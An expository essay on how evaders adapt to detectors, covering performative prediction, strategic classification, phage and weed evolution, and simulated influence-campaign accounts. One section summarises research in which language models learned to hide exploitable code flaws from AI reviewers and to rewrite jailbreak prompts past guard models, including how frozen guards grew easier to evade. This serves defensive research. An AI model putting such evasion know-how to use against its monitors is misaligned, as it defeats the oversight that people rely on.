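Most operators collect recent data, retrain the detector, deploy it, and repeat this a few weeks later, rather than solving a game. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when this routine converges on a stable detector. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

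They define two kinds of good model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk, which is a model's average error on the data that arise once people are using it. A performatively stable model stays the same if the operator retrains it on the data it gave rise to.

Imagine a detector with a single setting, θ. While the operator uses θ, the population responds, and the best setting for the resulting data is 1 + εθ, where ε measures how strongly the population reacts. Retraining therefore replaces θ with

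θ' = 1 + εθ

| Retrainings | θ when ε = 0.5 | θ when ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |

With ε = 0.5, the setting approaches 2, and each update halves the remaining distance. With ε = 1.2, each update causes a reaction larger than the update, so the setting diverges.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

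ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. β limits how fast the error function's slope changes as the data or parameters change, and γ is the function's least curvature, so a high γ means a sharply defined minimum. When the condition holds, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, which fits the table.

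If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With repeated retraining, the model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, although always predicting ½ would give a smaller average error.

Retraining can also converge on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model available. This can happen because each retraining finds the best model for the data already collected, without accounting for how that model will change the next batch. Perdomo and colleagues show, however, that stable and optimal models lie close together when the population reacts weakly and the error function is well behaved.

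*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier versions of the detector, as well as the latest one, converges for a broader class of problems. For example, suppose the population moves against the detector, so that θ' = 1 − 1.2θ. Retraining on only the latest data gives 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, with ever larger swings. Retraining on an equal mix of the last two rounds' data gives 0, 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66, 0.51, and eventually settles at about 0.45. With θ' = 1 + 1.2θ, the same mix only slows the growth and doesn't stop it.

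### Who leads and who follows

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the designer moves first, but an operator who keeps retraining seems to move second. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, show that the order depends on how often each side updates.

If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to find the messages most likely to get past it, so the filter's owner leads and the spammers follow. If the owner instead retrains the filter every couple of hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, the roles reverse. Beating the current filter is of little use to the spammers, because it will be replaced within hours. They need messages that will do well after the owner has retrained the filter in response.

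Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who coordinate to raise fares. The drivers all log off at once, wait for the pricing software to respond to the apparent shortage, and log back on when fares have risen.

In the standard problems that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, being the fast follower is at least as good for the owner, and often better. In one, which uses linear regression, people want a high score and can shift their features by up to a fixed amount. If that limit is 2 and the true relationship has strength 1, a slow owner suffers a loss of 0.40 from the manipulation, and people raise their scores by 0.40. A fast owner suffers a loss of 0.25, and people raise their scores by 0.50. People gain more in the second case because they shift by only 1 unit, knowing that if they shifted further, the fast owner would learn to give those features less weight. Following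 is also never worse for the owner in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

Updating quickly can still hurt the detector's owner when the two sides' interests partly overlap. Suppose a fake loan application costs a bank 3 if it gets through, and investigating one costs 4. A bank that commits for years to investigating every suspicious application may see no fakes and pay nothing. A bank that reconsiders its policy every week will notice that each investigation costs more than it saves. It will stop investigating, and many fakes will then get through at a cost of 3 each. The slow bank does better because applicants believe it will investigate. This kind of deterrence works only on adversaries that can anticipate a response, so it doesn't help with ryegrass.

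Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, give a similar warning based on an evolutionary model. In it, lenders set a low, medium or high threshold. Qualified applicants decide whether to put effort into raising their scores further, while unqualified applicants either improve, which is hard, or fake their details, which is easy. More successful strategies become more common among both lenders and applicants. In this model, faster retraining can lead to states in which faking by unqualified applicants prevails.

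In their baseline version, lenders tend to become strict, so applicants bear high costs. Telling rejected applicants how they could qualify produces a cycle instead. Lenders relax, faking increases, lenders become strict again, and applicants respond by improving. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) studies the same choice between faking and improving over a series of increasingly difficult classifiers, and looks for sequences that reward honest effort in the long run. This is encouraging for lenders and schools, but a malware author has no honest way to make a malicious program qualify.

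Retraining quickly has another drawback, which these games leave out: an adversary who can influence the training data can poison it.

### Secrecy and randomisation

Updating a detector takes resources, so its owner might prefer to hide the rule and leave it alone. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this can work for long, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. If a lender has a secret threshold on a 100-point scale, someone who can submit test applications can find it to within a point in seven attempts by halving the remaining range each time. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek developed efficient ways to do this for linear classifiers with many features and demonstrated them on real spam data.

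Keeping the classifier secret can even increase the designer's mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) compares a designer who publishes each new classifier with one who doesn't, so that people have to guess from a weighted average of past classifiers. If each older classifier counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, secrecy can multiply the designer's mistakes by 10 in the worst case.

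The reason is that secrecy also deprives the designer of information. When the rule is public, people who can't reach the threshold don't change anything, so the designer sees their true features. When it is secret, they may change their features based on a wrong guess about it, which makes the data harder to learn from. The result concerns worst cases and deterministic algorithms, and assumes that some classifier could have made no mistakes, so it doesn't show that secrecy usually backfires. Partial disclosure is another option. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) cites work by Cohen and colleagues in which releasing some information about the classifier improved its accuracy.

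An owner can also make the detector unpredictable by randomising it. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) cites an earlier finding that randomised linear classifiers can be substantially more accurate than deterministic ones when people respond strategically.

In the two-disguise game, suppose the operator tosses a coin for each message to decide which detector to use. Both disguises then lose 45% of their messages, so neither has an advantage and the cycle stops. But the operator caught more, 59%, by always targeting the previous round's more popular disguise. Randomising is worthwhile if the spammers adapt quickly, because spammers who could see which detector was running and switch disguise at will would completely evade an operator who targets the popular disguise, but would still lose 45% of their messages to one who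 randomises.

Randomisation works badly if evaders can try again. A spammer who sends the same message five times, with a fresh coin toss for each copy, has a 98% chance of getting at least one through. Randomisation also does nothing to stop disguise C, which neither detector recognises.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs, which they admit is unlikely in practice. Errors about costs can matter a lot. If books cost half what the school thought, families will buy up to 200 of them, and the raised threshold of 300 will admit everyone who started with more than 100, the same problem the school had before it raised the threshold. Still, rough estimates may often be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using costs that were deliberately somewhat wrong, and it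 beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming.

Most of these models also assume that people choose the best available response, which *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* calls a strong assumption in practice. Many people just copy what worked for someone else, and Couto and colleagues cite research in which more imitation meant less harm to the classifier. Weeds and parasites don't plan, so models in which successful strategies spread suit them better than models in which individuals choose the best response.

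Perdomo and colleagues assume that a small change in the detector causes only a small change in the data. That is reasonable for a million loan applicants, since only the few near the threshold will change what they do. It is much less reasonable for one spammer who sends a million copies of a template and replaces it as soon as it stops working.

They also assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever someone deploys it. But an evolving population's response also depends on earlier deployments. In the odds model, for instance, evasion spread much faster the second time the farmer used the same detector, because evaders were left over from the first time.

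Finally, in most of these models the designer eventually learns the truth about each case. In the game that Shao and colleagues analyse, for instance, the designer sees the correct answer after every decision. The owner of a real spam filter doesn't find out whether an unreported message in the inbox was spam. If the owner retrains the filter on its own classifications, the spam it missed goes into the training data as legitimate mail.

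## Controlled experiments with fixed and adapting detectors

The models in the last two sections start from assumptions about how a population responds to a detector. An experimenter can measure that response, and can keep one side fixed to find out how much of the other side's change depends on the first side adapting.

### Ryegrass selected to look like wheat

Coleman's ryegrass experiment comes closest to the case of a camera-guided sprayer. According to Coleman, no earlier experiment had shown that selection can make ryegrass more like wheat. The heritability he measured is high enough that a few seasons of strong selection could move the average a long way.

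The result's implications for cameras depend partly on whether software or a person chose the parent plants. Coleman told GROW that his team was running greenhouse selection experiments, then at an early stage, with an image algorithm trained to classify plants as wheat or annual ryegrass. When software chooses the parents, the plants should shift towards whatever features it uses, including some that a person might never notice. Selection by a person measuring leaves shows that wheat-like form is heritable, but not that a camera can select for it.

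Ryegrass could also come to look much more like wheat without the software missing more of it. The change might not carry it across the decision boundary, and broader leaves wouldn't fool software that relies on colour. There is some reason to expect more misses, since Coleman also tested open-source recognition models on plants at different growth stages and found significant confusion between classes that look alike. A direct test would show the same frozen software both selected ryegrass and unselected ryegrass grown beside it, and count how many of each it missed.

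### Jays and digital moths

In Alan Bond and Alan Kamil's *Visual predators select for crypticity and polymorphism in virtual prey* (2002), blue jays searched for digital moths on computer screens, and a program bred each generation of moths from the last. Moths that the jays found were much less likely to reproduce. Over the generations, the moths became significantly harder to detect. They also became more varied than moths in control lines, which had either no selection or selection that did not depend on how common a moth's pattern was.

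Jays learn, so they are adaptive detectors. They often missed unusual moths, probably because they had learned to look for the patterns they met most often. This gives any rare pattern an advantage, as in the game with two spam disguises. A frozen detector would favour moths that are hard for it to detect, whether or not their patterns are rare, so it would not necessarily keep the moths varied.

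*Coevolution of Camouflage* (Craig Reynolds, 2023) uses simulated predators instead of birds. The prey are colour textures placed on photographs, and they evolve while the predators learn to find them. The simulation can produce effective camouflage, but a run in which both sides change can't by itself show how much the predators' learning contributed.

### Phages as detectors

Experiments can run much longer with bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. A phage attaches to a particular molecule on a bacterium's surface, multiplies inside the cell and bursts it. It therefore acts as a detector that removes bacteria carrying the molecule and leaves those that have lost or altered it. Unlike a spam filter, which keeps running until somebody replaces it even if it catches nothing, phages reproduce only by infecting bacteria and die out if they can't.

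The most intensively studied pair is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* SBW25 and the phage Φ2. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014) describes experiments in which the two co-evolved for about 450 bacterial generations. For the first 200 to 250 generations, they were in an arms race. A mutation that made bacteria resistant would spread, followed by a mutation that let phages infect those bacteria. Over time, bacteria came to resist more types of phage, and phages came to infect more types of bacteria.

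The race then slowed because bacteria grow less well when they alter their surface molecules, and phages that can infect many hosts also seem to grow more slowly. From then on, the populations cycled, with phages evolving to infect whichever bacteria were common. The same pair of populations can thus go through an arms race and then a cycle, and an operator who has seen only the arms race might expect it to last indefinitely.

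Biologists tell the stages apart with a time-shift test, in which they thaw frozen samples and expose bacteria from one date to phages from other dates. In an arms race, later phages infect the bacteria more often than earlier ones do. In a cycle, bacteria tend to be most resistant to the phages of their own time.

In *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution* (2010), Steve Paterson and colleagues let some Φ2 phages evolve alongside evolving SBW25 bacteria and gave others a constant type of bacterium. The phages' genomes changed far faster when the bacteria could evolve too, especially in the genes involved in infection. This is good evidence that co-evolution speeds up evolution. But the experiment doesn't test a frozen detector, because it fixed the bacteria, which correspond to the evaders, and let the phages, which correspond to the detector, adapt.

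In *Running with the Red Queen* (2011), Levi Morran and colleagues held the attacker fixed instead. They exposed nematode worms, which can either fertilise themselves or mate with males, to *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that kills them. Some worms faced the same original strain every generation, while others faced a strain that was evolving with them. Mating became more common and then declined among worms exposed to the fixed strain, but stayed common among those exposed to the evolving one. Worms that could only fertilise themselves went extinct when exposed to the evolving strain.

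Mating reshuffles genes into new combinations. The worms facing a fixed strain probably adapted to it once and then gained little from the extra variety. This suggests that a fixed detector may cause a burst of adaptation followed by little change, whereas an adapting one keeps the population changing. The analogy is loose, because malware writers can keep experimenting whether or not the detector changes.

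### Why many laboratory races stop

Not all races between bacteria and phages last as long as the one between SBW25 and Φ2. In each cycle of a race, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then evolve to overcome it. Koskella and Brockhurst report that most early experiments used a laboratory strain of *E. coli* and lasted from half a cycle to one and a half cycles. The races ended when a type of bacterium appeared that the phages could not infect.

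Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin explained this by the difference in how many mutations can help each side. Many different mutations let a bacterium escape by losing or altering the molecule that the phage attaches to, but few let the phage attach to the altered molecule or to a different one. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) cites their estimate that in a 15-millilitre culture with a million phages per millilitre, suitable phage mutants would arise at a rate of 1.6 per 100,000 hours, or fewer than one every seven years.

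The same imbalance affects some detectors that people build, such as malaria tests that detect HRP2. But engineers don't have to wait for a lucky mutation, so a short arms race between bacteria and phages doesn't imply that one between spammers and filters will be short.

Some of the early races may also have been short because of the strains used. *E. coli* B had lived in laboratories for a long time and has several defects in a surface molecule to which many phages attach. The phages had spent many generations specialising on it. Koskella and Brockhurst contrast these strains with bacteria taken more recently from a leaf, the ocean and a disease outbreak, which all sustained longer races. Even *E. coli* B had an extensive race with one phage after the phage evolved to attach to a molecule it had never used.

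Survival of both sides doesn't prove that they are co-evolving. In many early experiments, most bacteria became resistant but a few phages persisted. Dennehy thinks this was most likely because some susceptible bacteria survived in films on the walls of the culture vessel and kept the phages supplied with hosts. When Schrag and Mittler prevented the films from forming, the phages went extinct. Likewise, a filter that still catches some spam every day may be catching only messages from spammers who never tried to evade it.

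Evasion can also have disadvantages that laboratory experiments miss. One bacterium that infects plants escapes a phage by losing the hair-like structures that the phage attaches to. The loss didn't measurably slow its growth in a flask, but in the wild the bacterium uses those structures to hold on to leaves, so losing them would harm it there.

### Two phages at once

Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, tested whether two phages are harder for bacteria to escape than one. They used Φ2 and a second phage so similar that it was probably a contaminant from an earlier experiment. Even so, bacteria that had become resistant to the second phage were still susceptible to Φ2, and only about half of those resistant to Φ2 also resisted the second phage.

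For 12 days, twelve populations of bacteria were exposed to Φ2, twelve to the second phage and twelve to both. In time-shift tests, bacteria exposed to one phage showed the usual arms race. With Φ2 alone, the estimated chance that a bacterium was susceptible fell from 3.2% for day-4 bacteria to 0.05% for day-12 bacteria. Bacteria exposed to both phages became resistant by day 4, but their resistance then stopped increasing while the phages kept getting better at infecting them.

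Adding a second phage didn't prevent evasion. On average across the experiment, 91% of bacteria in the mixed treatment resisted phages from the same point in the experiment, compared with 88% and 87% in the single-phage treatments. But this resistance declined over time only when both phages were present. Castledine and colleagues suggest that mutations that provide resistance to both phages are rarer, or slow the bacteria's growth more.

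They also cite earlier work suggesting that bacteria cope more easily when they meet different phages one after another than all at once. This favours running two detectors together over alternating between them, as in the spam game. But both phages were evolving during the experiment, so it doesn't show how long two frozen detectors would keep working.

### Changing conditions

The environment can also slow an arms race. In *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, Harrison, Laine and colleagues (2013) moved SBW25 and Φ2 to fresh flasks every two days for about 120 bacterial generations. Some populations always had a medium amount of food. Others alternated between rich broth and broth a tenth as strong, switching at every transfer, every second transfer or every fourth transfer.

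Bacterial resistance evolved most slowly in the populations that switched at every transfer. It evolved faster in those that switched every fourth transfer than in those kept under constant conditions. Poor broth supports fewer bacteria, and so fewer mutants, and it makes resistance more harmful to the bacteria's fitness. Fast switching therefore kept interrupting the spread of resistance.

To see how long this spread takes, Harrison and colleagues mixed two versions of the bacterium that differed only in a colour marker. If one colour came to make up more than 99% of a population, a beneficial mutation was probably responsible. In rich broth with phages, this took an average of 3.5 transfers, or about 26 generations. In poor broth, it didn't happen within ten transfers. It also happened in rich broth without phages, in 6.6 transfers, because the bacteria were adapting to the flask itself.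 Without that control, it would have been easy to credit the phages with all of the evolution.

Harrison and colleagues changed the food and not the phage, so they didn't test whether an operator could keep evasion from spreading by switching detectors faster than it can spread. Poor broth weakened the advantage of resistance in their experiment, but switching between two strict detectors wouldn't weaken the advantage of evasion in the same way.

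### Fresh evaders against frozen detectors

The most direct test of frozen detectors comes from software. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied detectors for influence campaigns in which governments run networks of misleading social media accounts. They trained several detectors, froze them, and trained new simulated accounts to evade each one.

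The simulated accounts began by imitating real accounts that Twitter had removed. For each post, an account chose an emotion, whether to write something new or retweet, and how long to wait, from ten seconds to a day. A fixed language model wrote the text. The detector read the account's posts in order, and after each one it could flag the account, pass it as harmless, or wait for more. An account trained to evade gained a point if the detector passed it and lost one if the detector flagged it. The account could not see the detector's internal scores.

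One detector learned only from 12 archived campaigns. Another trained against a simulated opponent that was simultaneously training against it. For the remaining two, Tian and Rizoiu ran ten such games, with opponents that had different starting points and aims, and then trained each detector on the opponents from all ten. One trained on them in random order, and the other from easiest to hardest.

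The fresh evaders came in three types. Before the test, some had learned only to imitate real accounts, some had also learned to attract engagement, and some had practised against a separate detector. For each frozen detector, the table gives results for the type it missed most.

| Detector's training before freezing | Misses at the start | Misses after fresh training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
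| Archived campaigns | 46% | 81% | 12% |
| One co-evolving opponent | 33% | 64% | 13% |
| Ten opponents, random order | 22% | 37% | 11% |
| Ten opponents, easiest first | 15% | 23% | 10% |

All four detectors got worse, as expected for a fixed detector facing an adapting population, but by very different amounts. One type of evader was getting past the archive-trained detector more than half the time after only 14 rounds of training, whereas no evader reached that rate within 100 rounds against the detector trained from easiest to hardest. The better detectors' false alarm rates were no higher, so their advantage didn't come from flagging more people.

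Training against a single opponent made the detector specialize in that type of evader. It missed 31% of new evaders of that type, but 64% of those that started by only imitating real accounts. So an operator who updates a detector against last month's most successful evader may do little to stop other types.

None of the four detectors could adapt during the attack, so the experiment doesn't compare fixed detectors with adaptive ones. It shows that two frozen detectors can differ greatly in how long they stay effective. The best one had an advantage that a deployed detector wouldn't have, because the fresh evaders had the same aims and the same limited set of choices as the opponents in its training. Real evaders could buy old accounts, hire people or move to another platform. Even the best detector's miss rate had risen by 6 to 8 percentage points after 100 rounds, and there was no evidence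 that it would level off.

A test on real accounts gave more encouraging results. Tian and Rizoiu set each detector's threshold to flag 10% of harmless accounts, then tested both detectors on an archive of accounts linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The detector trained on archived accounts from other campaigns caught 42% of them, and the one trained on simulated evaders, from easiest to hardest, caught 73%. Unlike the campaigns used to train the first detector, the GRU accounts rarely retweeted and posted mostly by hand through Twitter's website. Training against simulated evaders apparently helped the second detector catch real accounts that behaved unusually. However, Twitter had already found every account in the archive by some other means, so the test provides little evidence about campaigns that nobody has caught.

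Some of the archive-trained detector's weakness had nothing to do with evasion. Tian and Rizoiu scored several standard detectors with F₁, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.5 here. The detectors averaged 0.84 to 0.92 on the state actor they were trained on, but 0.52 to 0.55 on a different one, even though nobody in the archives was responding to them. An operator who saw the same drop after deploying one of these detectors might wrongly attribute it to evolution.

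### What evasion costs a propagandist

The same experiments provide a rare measurement of how much engagement accounts give up to evade detection. An influence campaign has to attract an audience as well as stay hidden, so Tian and Rizoiu trained some simulated accounts to attract engagement, some to evade detection, and some to do both. Another model predicted how many reactions each post would get.

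Accounts trained only for engagement became easier to catch. The most successful ones retweeted emotional posts about once a minute, as many of the archived campaigns had done. As this training went on, a frozen detector's score rose from 0.73 to 0.92. Selection for something other than evasion can thus push a population back towards forms that an old detector recognises.

Accounts trained only to evade detection waited longer between posts and retweeted less if they had first practised against another detector, so they came to resemble ordinary users. The detector took an average of 9.1 steps to classify them, compared with 3.2 for accounts that only imitated the archives.

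Evasion alone raised these accounts' survival against a frozen detector by 32 percentage points. When they pursued both aims, they gave up only 3 of those points and gained about 11 predicted reactions per post. The other two types each gave up 12 points of survival. The penalty for evasion therefore depended on the type of account, so using a single value of c, as in the odds model, would be misleading here. The reactions were predicted by a model, and real audiences may respond differently.

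### Attackers and reviewers that train together

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared an adapting opponent with a frozen one more directly. They trained language models to review software changes while other models tried to hide security flaws in them. An attacker was rewarded for a flawed change only if the change completed a genuine programming task, passed the software's tests and contained a flaw that a real exploit could use. The reward was larger if the reviewers failed to recognise the flaw.

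Each side was a population of four variants of the same base model. Every 50 rounds, the training program discarded the weakest variant and replaced it with a randomly altered copy of a survivor or a blend of two survivors. This is closer to biological evolution than most machine learning is, although the variants also learned by ordinary training between replacements.

The next table shows how well different reviewers did on four applications they were not trained on. Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed changes a reviewer flags and the share of harmless changes it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

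| Reviewer's training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Security examples only | 59.3% |
| Frozen attackers | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one reviewer, both adapting | 61.4% |
| Four reviewers, no co-evolution | 62.2% |
| Populations of attackers and reviewers, both adapting | 64.8% |

Letting the attackers adapt improved the reviewers' performance by four percentage points. Pahwa and colleagues conclude that the gain from co-evolution vanishes against a frozen opponent, but this is a slight exaggeration, because training against frozen attackers still beat security examples alone by 1.5 points. The table also shows that a single adapting pair did barely better than the reviewers that faced frozen attackers, and slightly worse than four reviewers without any co-evolution. As in the influence study, variety among the opponents seems to have mattered as much as their ability to adapt.

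The attackers' success rate against the current reviewers averaged 14%, with no clear trend. This could happen if both sides kept adapting to each other, as in Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, or if both had stopped learning. To tell which, Pahwa and colleagues tested later versions of each side against opponents frozen at the start. The attackers' success rate rose from 19% to 37%, and the reviewers' accuracy from 62% to 89%, so both sides had improved. That doesn't prove they improved because of each other, since a reviewer trained only against the original attackers would presumably also get better at catching them. The comparison with frozen attackers is better evidence on whether they did.

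Pahwa and colleagues applied the same method to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an AI model comply with requests it should refuse. The attackers rewrote prompts, and the defenders were guard models that screened them. With no guard, 36.0% of attacks succeeded. WildGuard, a guard model from other researchers, reduced this to 8.9%, and the co-evolved guard reduced it to 4.6%. The co-evolved guard was no more likely than WildGuard to block harmless prompts.

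WildGuard stayed frozen while the attackers trained against other guards, but their success rate against it rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. The co-evolved guard let through only 9.3% of the same attacks. A frozen detector can therefore become easier to evade for attackers that have trained against similar detectors but never against it. This makes it risky to assume that a little-used detector is safe because nobody is targeting it specifically.

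The code experiment is narrower than a real contest. The attackers could change how they hid a flaw, but the researchers fixed the types of flaw in advance, so no attacker could invent the equivalent of disguise C. Half of the test cases were flawed, a much higher share than normal. On the application used in training, the reviewer caught 84% of flawed changes and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. At these rates, if one change in a hundred were flawed, fewer than 8% of the reviewer's alerts would be correct.

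## Weeds in the field under hand weeding, herbicides and cameras

Experiments on detectors run for days or months, whereas Asian farmers have weeded rice by hand for many centuries. Barnyardgrass, one of the worst weeds of rice, now has a form that weeders struggle to tell from the crop.

### Barnyardgrass and hand weeding

Longjiang Fan, a crop scientist at Zhejiang University, was breeding rice when he began to wonder why the barnyardgrass in his paddies looked so much like the crop. In *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, he recounts how his team grew over 800 Chinese samples of the weed in one paddy in 2017, with three replicates of each, and repeated the trial with about 250 of them in 2018. Soil and water affect how a plant looks, so samples that look different when grown in the same field probably differ genetically.

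The team then sequenced the genomes of 328 samples from the Yangtze basin. Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) describes how plants from dry farmland differ from those in paddies:

| Trait | Dry farmland | Rice paddies |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Loose, or flat along the ground | Upright, with side shoots close to the main stem |
| Stem joints | Crooked | Straight |
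| Stem base | Red or purple | Green |
| Leaves | Loose | Compact |

Rice has all the traits in the right-hand column. The weed resembles rice most closely as a seedling, when weeders most need to find it. The two plants are easy to tell apart once they flower, but by then the weed has been competing with the rice for months.

The mimetic plants had less genetic diversity than the others and showed signs of a bottleneck, meaning they descend from relatively few ancestors. Selection also appeared to have changed stretches of the genome as mimicry evolved. These stretches contained 87 genes that probably affect a plant's architecture, including LAZY1, which controls the angle of the side shoots.

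The team estimates that the mimetic line split from the rest about 1,000 years ago, around the time of the Song dynasty. China's economic centre was then moving south to the Yangtze, the population was growing quickly and rice was replacing wheat as the staple. Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* adds that a fast-maturing variety called Champa rice arrived in the same period and allowed two harvests a year. The pressure to grow rice may well have led farmers to weed more carefully.

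The genomes are good evidence that selection favoured an upright form, but they don't establish that weeders did the selecting, because upright plants might also get more light in a dense stand of rice. Green stems are harder to explain by access to light, which makes hand weeding the more convincing explanation. The approximate date when the two lines separated is weaker evidence for hand weeding, because so much else about rice farming changed at the same time. We also can't use that date to work out how long mimicry took to evolve.

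Unlike a fixed classifier, farm workers learn, and they had every reason to look for any remaining differences between barnyardgrass and rice. Barnyardgrass still evolved to evade them. One remaining difference is the ligule, a small flap where the leaf meets the stem, which rice has and barnyardgrass lacks. According to Wedger, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of junglerice (Echinochloa colona) among Echinochloa species in Arkansas rice fields*, this is the only obvious difference between the two plants before they flower. A weeder could check for a ligule, but not on every seedling in a paddy. Being able to update a detector is of limited use if the remaining differences take too much work to measure.

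### Barnyardgrass in mechanised rice

Common barnyardgrass is a major weed in the United States, but the mimic never became widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main American rice region. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist at Washington University who worked on the genome analysis, speculates that this is because farmers there rely on machines, so there is much less selection for weeds that blend in.

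That is plausible, but the comparison is weak. It involves only two regions, which also differ in climate, herbicides and the weed seeds that happened to arrive. The American weed may also be a mimic. Wedger and colleagues, with Olsen as the corresponding author, write that botanists consider the form of barnyardgrass in flooded American paddies a rice mimic, and they describe its seedlings as nearly indistinguishable from rice.

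California's rice farming is also highly mechanised, yet one of its main weeds is late watergrass, a relative of barnyardgrass that is "also known as mimic", according to UC Weed Science. Late watergrass resembles cultivated rice in many traits more than it resembles common barnyardgrass. It is native to Asian rice fields, and *The weed flora of Californian rice fields* proposes that California's foreign rice weeds most likely arrived as contaminants in imported rice seed.

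So late watergrass is consistent with the idea that it takes hand weeding to produce a mimic. But it also shows that a mimic can do well for decades without hand weeding, which suggests that looking like rice does the weed little harm, at least in flooded fields. Late watergrass is absent from the South, and the simplest explanation may be that its seed never got established there. *Echinochloa in mid-southern U.S. and California rice* (Godar and Norsworthy, 2023) also reports that southern farmers mostly drill seed into dry soil, while Californians sow into water. The same weed might not thrive under both methods.

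Fan lists the fitness penalty of mimicry as an open question. He also asks whether barnyardgrass is losing its resemblance to rice now that herbicides have replaced much of the hand weeding. If the penalty is close to zero, mimicry should take a very long time to disappear under the odds model.

### Herbicides as detectors

A selective herbicide separates crop from weed by chemistry, regardless of what the weed looks like. *Fitness of Herbicide-Resistant Weeds* describes the spread of herbicides over the past 70 years, together with the expansion of farmland, as the strongest selection pressure weeds have ever experienced.

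In the rice fields of the American South, this selection worked on whole species as well as on individual plants. In the 1940s, farmers began using 2,4-D, which kills broadleaf weeds but spares grasses such as rice. Barnyardgrass, also a grass, could already survive it, and became the region's most prevalent rice weed. Farmers then relied on propanil, which rice survives by breaking it down with an enzyme. After almost 30 years, barnyardgrass evolved resistance to propanil, and resistant plants break it down much as rice does.

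Thirty years is slow by Gressel and Segel's formula. If a herbicide kills 90% of susceptible plants and seeds last five years, resistance reaches 1% of the population within 30 years, even if fewer than one plant in a quadrillion is resistant at the start. Either selection was much weaker than in this example, or the right mutation took a long time to appear.

From the early 1990s, southern farmers switched to drilling rice into dry fields and used a wider range of herbicides against barnyardgrass. Another species, junglerice, then spread. In 2024, Wedger and colleagues collected 84 plants from 23 rice fields in eastern Arkansas and identified them with a DNA test. Of these, 75 were junglerice and only five were likely to be barnyardgrass. The true share of junglerice may be even higher, because the researchers deliberately picked plants that looked different from each other, which probably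 over-represents rare types.

This shift between species resembles serotype replacement after vaccination. Farmers can miss it because even trained weed scientists struggle to tell junglerice from barnyardgrass. A farmer who treats them as one weed will see the herbicide failing and may blame resistance, even though the cause is a different species moving in.

Weeds of the same species can survive a herbicide by breaking it down faster or through a change in the herbicide's target. Researchers can often tell which by adding a second chemical that blocks the breakdown enzymes. If the plants start dying again, faster breakdown was protecting them. *A Cys-2088-Arg mutation in ACCase confers cross-resistance to ACCase-inhibiting herbicides* (2025) reports a barnyardgrass population for which two such blockers made no significant difference. The plants had a mutation in ACCase, the enzyme the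 herbicide normally disables, which plants need to make fatty acids. Changing one amino acid in the enzyme was enough to protect them against several herbicides that target it.

A changed target protects a plant only against herbicides that act on that target, so a farmer should still be able to kill it with a different kind of herbicide. Faster breakdown may also protect the plant against unrelated herbicides, including some it has never been sprayed with.

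Herbicide resistance is now very common. *Directional selection for flowering time leads to adaptive evolution in Raphanus raphanistrum* cites a 2016 count of 246 resistant weed species, and the International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database listed more than 270 by 2025. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2022) report in *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* that barnyardgrass and its relatives alone have evolved resistance to at least six groups of herbicide. They analysed 737 samples from 16 countries and found several different mutations in the herbicides' targets.

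### Annual ryegrass, the extreme case

Annual ryegrass has evolved resistance to more than a dozen kinds of herbicide. Paril, Pandey and colleagues (2022), in *Rounding up the annual ryegrass genome*, call it the most herbicide-resistant weed in the world. It was also the first weed reported to resist glyphosate, the world's most widely used herbicide.

The biology of ryegrass helps explain this. Ryegrass can produce up to 45,000 seeds per square metre in a wheat field, so even very rare mutations will turn up somewhere. A ryegrass plant can't fertilise itself, and wind carries its pollen, so resistance genes from different plants keep combining in new ways. Some of the seeds also stay dormant in the soil.

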